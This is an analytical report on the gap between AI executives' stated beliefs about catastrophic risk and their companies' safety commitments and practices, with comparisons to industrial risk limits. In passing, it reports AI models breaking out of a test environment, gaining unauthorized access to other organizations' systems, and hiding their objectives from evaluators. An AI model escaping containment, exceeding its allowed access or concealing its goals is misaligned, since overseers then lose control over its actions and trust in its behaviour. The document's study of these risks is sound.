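# The gap between AI leaders' stated beliefs about risk and their companies' safety practices

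## The companies, their promises and what counts as a gap

Several heads of leading AI companies have said publicly that the technology they are building could kill very large numbers of people or end human control over the future. Their companies are still racing one another to build it, while publishing policies for managing the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a short statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Since then, researchers, journalists and former employees have tried to assess how far the companies' promises and conduct match their leaders' statements.

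### The companies

Most of the evidence concerns the nine companies that a panel rated in July 2026 for the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

- Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Dario Amodei runs it. Anthropic (2026) describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It went public in November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).
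- OpenAI, under Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. Its head is Demis Hassabis, one of its founders.
- Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's company, owns Facebook and Instagram and develops its own models.
- xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes the chatbot Grok. It merged with Musk's rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, changed its name that July. Studies from before then call it xAI.
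- Mistral, in Paris, is the leading European developer. Arthur Mensch runs it.
- DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory that Liang Wenfeng founded and pays for largely out of his hedge fund.
- Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company under Eddie Wu, makes the Qwen models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its chief executive is Zhang Peng.

### The vocabulary

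A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, defines the frontier relative to the best existing systems, so a model is no longer a frontier model once newer ones overtake it.

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass death or comparable damage. Existential risk is the most extreme form of it, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The distinction matters when comparing what executives say with what their companies do. The executives' most quoted remarks are about extinction, while most company policies, as Bengio and colleagues describe them, concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own.

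P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand among AI researchers and in online rationalist circles. It is an imprecise measure because speakers differ over what counts as doom, what period they mean, and whether they are assuming that superhuman AI gets built at all. In 2023, for example, the researcher Paul Christiano gave two estimates that could each be called his p(doom): about 20 percent for an AI takeover, and about 50 percent for humanity having irreversibly ruined its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

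A safety framework is a published policy in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it watches for and explains how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no published framework at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

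Nine of METR's twelve frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that call for stronger precautions. OpenAI, for example, set one at the point where a model can give novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. Under these frameworks, if tests show that a model has reached a threshold, the company adds specified safeguards before releasing it or, in the gravest cases, before developing it further. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution.

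A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document a company publishes alongside a new model. It outlines how the company trained the model, the results of tests before release, and the model's known limitations.

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law compels. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges through an industry alliance. A voluntary commitment can later become a legal duty. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The distinction matters little for measuring a gap, because in both cases the company has told the public what it will do.

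### Three things to observe, three distances

This report distinguishes between stated beliefs, commitments and practice. A stated belief is what a leader has said on the record about how likely or severe an AI catastrophe is. A commitment is a company's published promise to act on the risk, whether or not the law requires it. Practice is what the company does about the risk, as far as outsiders can establish.

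Anthropic illustrates all three. It stated a belief about risk in the share prospectus it filed in October 2026, a document that a company's chief executive has to sign. The prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a commitment. An example of its practice is the 2025 release of Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it used because it could not show that the model was safely below a threshold.

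Three distances lie between these points:

- The commitment gap is the distance between the precautions a stated belief would call for and those the company promises.
- The compliance gap is the distance between what the company promises and what it does.
- The total gap is the distance between the precautions a stated belief would call for and those the company takes.

If precautions came in equal units, we could calculate the gaps by subtraction. Let B be the number that a leader's stated belief calls for, C the number the company promised and P the number it took. The commitment gap would be B − C, the compliance gap would be C − P, and the two would add up to the total gap, B − P.

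Suppose the chief executive of an invented company, Northmoor, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15 percent, and everyone agrees that this belief calls for ten precautions. These include outside audits, security good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the model, tests before the company's own staff start using it, and a halt to training whenever tests cannot rule out serious danger. Northmoor promises only two of the ten precautions. It will publish a system card with each release and test each model for help with biological weapons. It always does both on schedule, so its compliance gap is zero, and an auditor who checks only promises would find no fault. Its commitment gap and total gap are both eight, because it neither promises nor takes the other eight precautions.

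Suppose Northmoor instead promised eight of the ten precautions and carried out five. The same auditor would report three broken promises, and the report would probably make the news. Yet the company would be taking more than twice as many precautions as before, and its total gap would have shrunk from eight to five. Judging companies only by whether they keep their promises favors those that promise little.

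The compliance gap can also be negative, when a company does more than it has promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the commitments in companies' published frameworks, and it warns that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance than one with many, or the reverse.

Precautions do not come in equal units, and one halt to training might outweigh any number of system cards. There is also no agreed way to convert a probability of catastrophe into a list of precautions, so the commitment gap and the total gap both depend on a judgment about what a belief requires. The compliance gap is the easiest of the three to check, at least where the text is specific, because it is measured against a text anyone can read and doesn't depend on that judgment.

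These distinctions also help in interpreting other people's findings. One of the Future of Life Institute's conclusions in July 2026 was "Safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior", with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as the examples. This is closer to a compliance gap than to the total gap it resembles. The rhetoric in question was reassuring, and the institute compared it with the companies' commercial conduct and their positions on legislation. A leader who says that things are under control when they aren't presents a different problem from one who says that they are dangerous and carries on.

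### Why the gap is hard to measure

Outsiders can't observe what executives believe, only what they say to particular audiences, and a podcast host, a Senate committee and a prospective shareholder each give them reasons to emphasize different things. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, left two careful readers with nearly opposite impressions. Nolan, who covers technology for *Fortune*, called its risk section perhaps the wildest ever seen from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), who follows the company in detail, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", and also playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal business.

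Both may be right, since the warnings are extraordinary for a prospectus but may well be tame compared with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. The type of document also affects what the warnings say. Lawyers like to list every risk because disclosure protects a company against shareholder lawsuits, but nobody selling shares wants to frighten the buyers.

Even numerical estimates of risk can be ambiguous. Nolan describes Amodei's p(doom) of 10 to 25 percent as the probability that AI destroys humanity. But in September 2025 Amodei said there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of humanity's destruction.

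Companies' safety practices are partly secret. Developers keep private much of what they know about safety problems during training and their models' results on internal tests. They have some good reasons for this, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping attackers from learning about weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, so the published record may leave out the models that matter most. They also found few outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks. Most of the frameworks are recent, public information is scarce, and no standard external audit exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could inspect these companies, finds that a young group of assessors is doing increasingly rigorous work, but that it still falls significantly short of best practice in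 other industries.

The companies control most of the remaining record, since they write the frameworks, the system cards and the securities filings. The Future of Life Institute recruited independent experts as graders, but they relied on public material, much of it from the companies, and on the companies' answers to the institute's questionnaire. It is hard to say which way this skews the results. A company that publishes embarrassing test results gives critics something to quote, while one that publishes nothing may lose marks for secrecy but avoid specific criticism. Leaks, lawsuits and employee testimony provide some evidence outside the companies' control, but they appear unevenly and the people behind them have their own motives.

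### A gap is not a lie

A gap is a difference between words and actions, and it can exist without anyone lying, which means asserting something they believe to be false. A chief executive may sincerely think a catastrophe is fairly likely, but also think it would be more likely if only less careful rivals built the technology. Another may want precautions that the board or the investors refuse to pay for.

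*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* separates two kinds of weakness. Companies could already copy better risk governance from other industries, so its absence looks like a failure to adopt known practices. But methods for defining how much risk is tolerable, and for measuring that risk in a frontier model, may not exist yet.

A company that breaks a promise has failed to comply with it, but the promise was dishonest only if the company never meant to keep it. Proving that takes evidence of what people at the company thought when they made the promise, such as internal messages, because even a large gap between promise and practice doesn't show intent.

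Dishonesty can also leave no gap between stated beliefs and practices. If an executive privately fears a catastrophe but dismisses the risk in public, a company that takes few precautions will look consistent with what the executive says.

The same goes for an executive who sincerely dismisses the risk. The Future of Life Institute says Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk and at times dismisses it, and the panel ranked the company last of the nine. If Mistral's leaders believe what they say, its total gap could be close to zero. Anthropic ranked first, but it could easily have a larger gap than Mistral because of Amodei's public estimate of 10 to 25 percent. Any company could narrow its measured gap without adding safeguards if its chief executive publicly announced that they now considered the danger smaller.

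## What AI leaders have said about catastrophic risk

The commitment gap and the total gap both start from a stated belief, so measuring them requires knowing what a leader said, when, and in what setting. The setting matters because misleading statements have more serious consequences in some settings than in others. A chief executive who exaggerates on a podcast risks little more than embarrassment. An open letter is a permanent record that employees and regulators can quote back at its signers. Lying to Congress is a crime, and under US securities law, investors can sue the people who sign a share prospectus if it misleads them or omits something important.

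### Interviews, speeches and posts

The following table lists the remarks that had the fewest consequences for the speaker. The Future of Life Institute collected most of those made before late 2025, for an earlier edition of its index. The others come from three Axios articles, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and from Ortutay's Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

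| Speaker | Date and setting | Claim | Time span | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | 2014 | AI is humanity's "biggest existential threat" | None given | Future of Life Institute |
| Elon Musk | 2024, summit in Saudi Arabia | 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad" | None given | Future of Life Institute |
| Sam Altman | 2015 | AI will "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world" | None given | Future of Life Institute |
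| Sam Altman | 2023 | The bad outcome is "lights out for all of us" | None given | Future of Life Institute |
| Sam Altman | 2025, blog post | Living through runaway AI progress will feel "impressive but manageable" | None given | Future of Life Institute |
| Sam Altman | July 2026, to reporters | There is a "need to pace" AI | As models get more capable | Axios |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2023, interview | The world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change | None given | Future of Life Institute |
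| Demis Hassabis | 2025, interview | AI, like nuclear energy, could be "terribly destructive" | None given | Future of Life Institute |
| Dario Amodei | 2023, podcast | 10 to 25 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome | None given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025, interview | 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" | None given | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | September 2026 | AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet | Six to 12 months | Ortutay |
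| Mark Zuckerberg | 2024, podcast | Deception by AI is among the "longer-term theoretical risks" | None given | Future of Life Institute |
| Yann LeCun | October 2024, interview | Fears of existential risk are "complete B.S." | None given | Future of Life Institute |

Only Musk and Amodei gave numbers, and only Amodei put a date on a particular danger.

Altman has changed his tone the most. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that he seemed to have tempered his warnings. By the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, he was saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The size of the gap at OpenAI therefore depends heavily on which of his statements one uses. The same precautions could look adequate compared with his 2025 blog post but badly inadequate compared with what he said a year later.

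Google's executives emphasize different risks. Hassabis regularly discusses extreme risks in interviews and has called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". But Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company and controls its budget, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

LeCun has been the most outspoken of those who play down the danger. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the remark in the table. The Future of Life Institute also records his argument that nobody need worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until someone has at least some idea how to build a machine smarter than a cat. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, compared the discussion to a moral panic. Zuckerberg takes some dangers more seriously. He has said that worrying about biological weapons makes sense, and that the thought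 of an untrustworthy government or company controlling a very powerful AI keeps him up at night.

Arthur Mensch of Mistral told *The New York Times* in 2024 that he did not believe in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, and compared talk of it to talk of creating God. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips most developers use. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this.

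Leaders of some Chinese AI companies have said so little about catastrophic risk that there is hardly any stated belief to compare with their companies' safety practices. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng rarely speaks in public, and according to a Reuters report cited by the Future of Life Institute, Beijing told the company not to talk to the media without approval. His silence is not evidence of how worried he is.

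### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The estimates cover different outcomes, so Amodei's slightly higher figure doesn't show that he is more worried than Musk. Musk was talking about AI going "bad" and Amodei about a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, gives 10 to 20 percent for human extinction.

One person with a fixed set of beliefs could honestly give very different figures. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that someone builds superhuman AI this century. If that happens, she sees a 25 percent chance that humans permanently lose control, and she thinks 40 percent of those cases would end in extinction. Her p(doom) could be any of the following:

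- 25 percent, if she assumes that someone builds superhuman AI and counts any permanent loss of control as doom.
- 20 percent, if she also allows for the chance that nobody builds it (0.8 × 0.25).
- 8 percent, if she counts only extinction (0.8 × 0.25 × 0.4).
- 5 percent, if she counts only extinction in the next ten years and puts the chance of superhuman AI by then at 50 percent (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4).

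None of these includes the chance that people use AI to cause a catastrophe deliberately, which some speakers add in.

The probability estimates are also imprecise. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", which presumably applies to his own estimate too. Axios adds that people inside an AI company can use 10 percent to mean that they are extremely uncertain about an unprecedented technology. Published estimates range from LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" to 99.99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist. A figure like Amodei's is therefore good evidence only that he doesn't claim the danger is negligible.

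### Open letters

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the *Statement on AI Risk*, said it wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to let experts see how many others shared the concern. xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu also signed, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The Future of Life Institute lists no signers at Meta.

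Signing together made it easier for rivals, since nobody had to look like the only alarmist. The sentence they signed contains no probability or date, and no task for any particular company. In October 2025, Zhang Peng of Z.ai signed a much more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Z.ai, the company he runs, had no published safety framework as of July 2026.

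On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. AI systems could then help design their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and capabilities might grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". If that happens, society may need to slow development to gain time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical and governance tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

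The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Of these, 867 were named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) counted 1,224 signatures the next day, and *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (Le360, 2026) reported 1,273 the day after that. Most of the signatures came on the first day, probably because the organizers had gathered them beforehand.

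Mowshowitz also reproduces Andrew Trask's rough estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8 percent of staff signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and Google DeepMind. Many of the most senior people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Zhao wrote that rapid progress would bring "unprecedented social and safety risks", a very different view from the one LeCun used to express at Meta. Hassabis was not among the prominent signers Mowshowitz lists, but Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, wrote that Hassabis had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

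The signers asked for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. They wanted the option of a pause later. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and said, "They don't want a pause" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many people still took the statement for a demand to slow down immediately, as in ABC11's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

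Some people went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and his colleague Micah Carroll thought an international slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Anthropic had already called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like the companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. These are stated beliefs rather than commitments, since neither the signers nor their employers promised to do anything differently.

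### Testimony

Amodei's 2023 warning to US senators was unusual because it gave a timeframe. He said that AI could make it possible to create biological weapons within two to three years, a period that ended in July 2026. In October, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its most capable models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. That is fairly close to the forecast, though helping people who are trying to develop a weapon is less than making one possible, and the assessment is Anthropic's own.

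Musk told senators in September 2023 that there was "some chance – above zero" that AI would kill everyone. Like most forecasts, this statement would be hard to prove false, so the penalties for lying to Congress deter dishonest forecasts less than one might expect.

Testimony can reveal more about the precautions a leader wants. In 2023 Altman urged senators to require federal licenses and outside audits for AI companies. Two years later he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He was now publicly asking for weaker precautions. He may have become less afraid of the technology, or more afraid of badly designed rules or of China, but his testimony alone doesn't show which.

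### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. The prospectus gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its section on risk factors, which lists things that could hurt an investor, starts on page 26 and fills 93 of the document's 335 pages by Ortutay's count. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, used 38 of the more than 250 pages in its own prospectus for risk factors.

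ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central passage in full. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", both "within our organization" and by researchers, regulators and others, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These risks apply if companies develop and run such systems without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, and particularly if someone misuses or weaponizes them or lets them act with great autonomy. The passage is much milder than Amodei's 25 percent estimate, since Anthropic gives no probability and doesn't say whether its management shares the concerns. Mowshowitz complained that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and only in the passive voice.

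The catastrophe depends on safeguards being inadequate, and other passages suggest that they may well be. Anthropic describes its own safeguards against misuse and misbehavior as "incomplete" and acknowledges that people have already got around them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's concession that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Because Claude increasingly does the company's research, including its safety research, a misaligned model could undermine that work. Models have also become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic says its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline".

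Anthropic warns that its current insurance policies may not provide "sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It adds that no single insurer could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, and that the whole industry together might not be able to either. Because shareholders can lose only what they invested, the victims would bear any damage beyond the company's insurance and assets.

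Anthropic wrote these warnings for investors, though, and many of them end by describing harm to its business or reputation. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) objected that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public.

The figure in his title comes from a comparison that Mills published. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, against 50,400 for Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012. Word count is a poor measure of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which hardly anyone considers a catastrophic risk, yet its risk factors are within 20,000 words of Anthropic's. Much of Anthropic's list concerns ordinary business risks, such as the cost of computing power, dependence on a few large customers and local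 opposition to data centers.

Risk factors can also overstate what a company believes, since lawyers list dangers to guard against lawsuits, and words such as "could" and "may" keep almost any warning true. Anthropic had a further reason to include human extinction, because weeks before the filing Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, had publicly put the chance of it happening within a decade at over 10 percent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question of how the company's lawyers would handle his statement. Leaving extinction out after that would have been reckless, whatever Amodei privately thinks.

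These conditional warnings are less informative than statements of fact, which can turn out to be false. For example, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

According to Mowshowitz, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI do the work of improving AI, and the company tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Amodei and the other signers of the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, wanted the world to be able to slow this same process. The two positions are consistent, since the signers' complaint was that nobody can slow down alone without falling behind, but investors have no reason to expect Anthropic to slow down first.

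### Whether the statements reveal belief

Some critics think the warnings are marketing. They argue that frightening people may attract investors and customers, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful, and that strict rules may keep out smaller competitors. The accusation came up again in September 2026, when many people, according to Axios, read Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or a deliberate attempt to frighten people shortly before the share sale. Anthropic does benefit from its reputation for safety. Ortutay observes that it courts business customers by stressing how seriously it takes the issue.

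The simplest version of this theory, that the companies invented the fear to sell their products, is unlikely given how early some of the warnings came. Musk called AI the biggest existential threat nine years before he founded xAI. Altman published an essay on why people should fear machine intelligence in 2015, the year OpenAI began and long before it had anything to sell. These warnings don't rule out commercial motives for emphasizing risk today.

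Anthropic's prospectus is a better test of whether warnings about extinction are a pitch to investors. If fear of extinction sold shares, the company should have emphasized it there, but it gave the subject only a brief, heavily qualified passage. That is hard to reconcile with the warnings being a pitch to investors, although fear might still work on customers or politicians.

Others argue that executives are more frightened than they let on. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, complained that *Pacing the Frontier* plays down the danger. He thought the public would take a phrase like "emerging risks" to mean models hacking companies, while signers could take it to mean machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous on purpose but defended it, because a blunter text would have attracted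 fewer signatures. If he is right, the statement shows only the minimum that all the signers could accept, and many of them are probably more worried than it suggests.

Anthropic's staff similarly describe the risk in stronger terms than the company's filings do. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Seven weeks later, the company's prospectus read "concerns have been raised". This suggests that formal documents are unlikely to contain the strongest version of what people at these companies believe. It doesn't prove that Amodei is hiding anything, since employees who speak out may be more worried than their bosses.

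Hinton, Schulman and LeCun have kept their views on catastrophic risk as their interests changed, so all three are probably sincere. Hinton left Google in 2023 and still puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 percent. Schulman signed the 2023 statement while at OpenAI and the 2026 one while at a competitor. LeCun has left Meta to found his own company, AMI Labs, and is as dismissive of the risk as ever.

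## What a stated probability of catastrophe would require of a company

Measuring the commitment gap or the total gap requires a way to decide which precautions a belief calls for. Regulators of other dangerous industries have had to decide how much risk is acceptable, and many have set numerical limits. AI companies mostly haven't. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung noted in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that the companies did not appear to have clear limits on how likely and how severe a harm they would accept. The companies' capability thresholds are only a proxy for how likely a model is to cause harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no explicit limit of this kind in one framework it graded, and recommended that the company state the most risk it would accept from each kind of danger, ideally as a probability and a severity.

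### From a p(doom) to a yearly risk

Suppose a chief executive thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Many industrial risk limits are yearly, so comparing this estimate with them requires converting it to a yearly risk. The chance of surviving the decade is 0.9. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving each year is 0.9^(1/10), so the yearly risk is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), which is about 1.05 percent, or 1 in 95.

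In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets limits on the annual risk of death from an activity. The limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when others impose the activity on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between that level and the limits, it tolerates a risk only if the operator has assessed it properly, has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable and keeps reviewing it.

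Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. That risk is 1.05 percent a year, about 105 times HSE's limit for the public. HSE puts the ordinary risk of death from all causes at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, so the executive believes that AI roughly doubles the average person's chance of dying in any given year. Meeting the limit would require the ten-year probability to fall from 10 percent to about 0.1 percent.

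The individual limit works badly for catastrophes that most people would survive. If the executive's catastrophe instead killed 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people, each person's yearly risk would be roughly 1 in 10,000, which is about the limit. HSE has a separate test for accidents with many victims, and considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if it is estimated to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The executive's catastrophe is about 50 times more likely than that in any given year and would kill over a million times as many people.

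HSE calls these figures guidelines and says they "rarely bite", because most industries do much better. In the late 1990s, for example, the yearly risk of dying from a gas accident in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million. HSE also says the 50-death test applies directly only to major industrial installations. The framework is old, but HSE said in 2025 that it was republishing it and did not intend to change the principles.

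### Nuclear and aviation limits

*Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) benchmark for damage to a reactor's core as less than 1 in 10,000 per year. HSE's limit is the same number, but it applies to a death, which is much more serious than core damage. The containment building may still hold the radioactive material after the core is damaged, and the NRC's guideline for a large release is 1 in 1,000,000. Both NRC figures are for a single reactor. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the core damage benchmark would have about a 1 percent chance of core damage somewhere each year, which is about how likely the executive in the example thinks human extinction is.

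Under *AC 25.1309-1B*, the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, a failure that would kill several people should have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused 10 percent of them. That gave a target of one in 10 million per flight hour for all system faults together. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible faults of this kind and gave each an equal share of the target, or one in a billion. Someone who flies 50 hours a year on aircraft that only just meet the target faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 200,000 from such faults.

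| Source | Probability | Counted per | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSE | 1 in 10,000 | Person, per year | Death of a member of the public |
| HSE | 1 in 5,000 | Industrial site, per year | Accident killing 50 or more |
| NRC | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor, per year | Core damage |
| NRC | 1 in 1,000,000 | Reactor, per year | Large release of radioactive material |
| FAA | About 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Type of failure, per flight hour | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft |
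| Invented executive | About 1 in 95 | Whole world, per year | Human extinction |

Neither American regulator treats its number as sufficient. The NRC decided that its risk estimates were too uncertain to use the goals as licensing requirements. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* describes a 2025 order directing the agency to rewrite its regulations and guidance, so this approach may change. The FAA says its figures are not accident-rate goals, and it generally forbids any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

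HSE's rule for a risk above the limit is the most demanding. It prohibits the activity, whatever the benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. In 1967, for example, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because controlling workers' exposure was so difficult. Under the same rule, an AI company that put the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent would have to make its technology about 100 times safer or stop.

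### The participation argument

HSE's limit covers one operator's activity, but the executive's 10 percent estimate covers everyone who develops AI. Dividing the risk equally among the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* would still put each about 12 times over the limit. An equal split also assumes that the risk would shrink if one company stopped developing AI, and many people in the industry think it could grow.

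Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. On this view, a company should be judged by how much it raises or lowers the total risk.

If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent with the company in the race and would be 12 percent without it, taking part lowers the risk by two percentage points. If the catastrophe is extinction, that would save 160 million lives on average, so a company that believed this would have a strong reason to continue. But if the risk would be 9 percent without the company, taking part raises it by one point.

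Whether the company reduces risk by staying therefore depends on how high the risk would be without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose the company's own models account for three of the ten percentage points of risk and its rivals' models for seven. Staying reduces the total only if the company's presence lowers the risk from its rivals by more than three points. It might do so by sharing safety research or persuading governments to regulate, but it might also make its rivals more dangerous by giving them a reason to hurry. An outsider would see the same company and the same safeguards whether the risk without it was 12 percent or 9 percent. A leader's p(doom) doesn't help either, because it normally describes the world with the company in it.

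Every competitor can argue at the same time that leaving would make things worse. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if three developers all continue, 12 percent if only one leaves and 1 percent if all three stop. Each is right that leaving alone would raise the risk, so they all stay and the risk remains at 10 percent. But if each one's reason for staying is that it is more careful than the other two, they cannot all be right.

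An executive who relies on this argument therefore has a strong reason to want everyone to stop or slow down together, which the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted to make possible. One precaution the executive's belief calls for, then, is supporting rules that bind all the companies.

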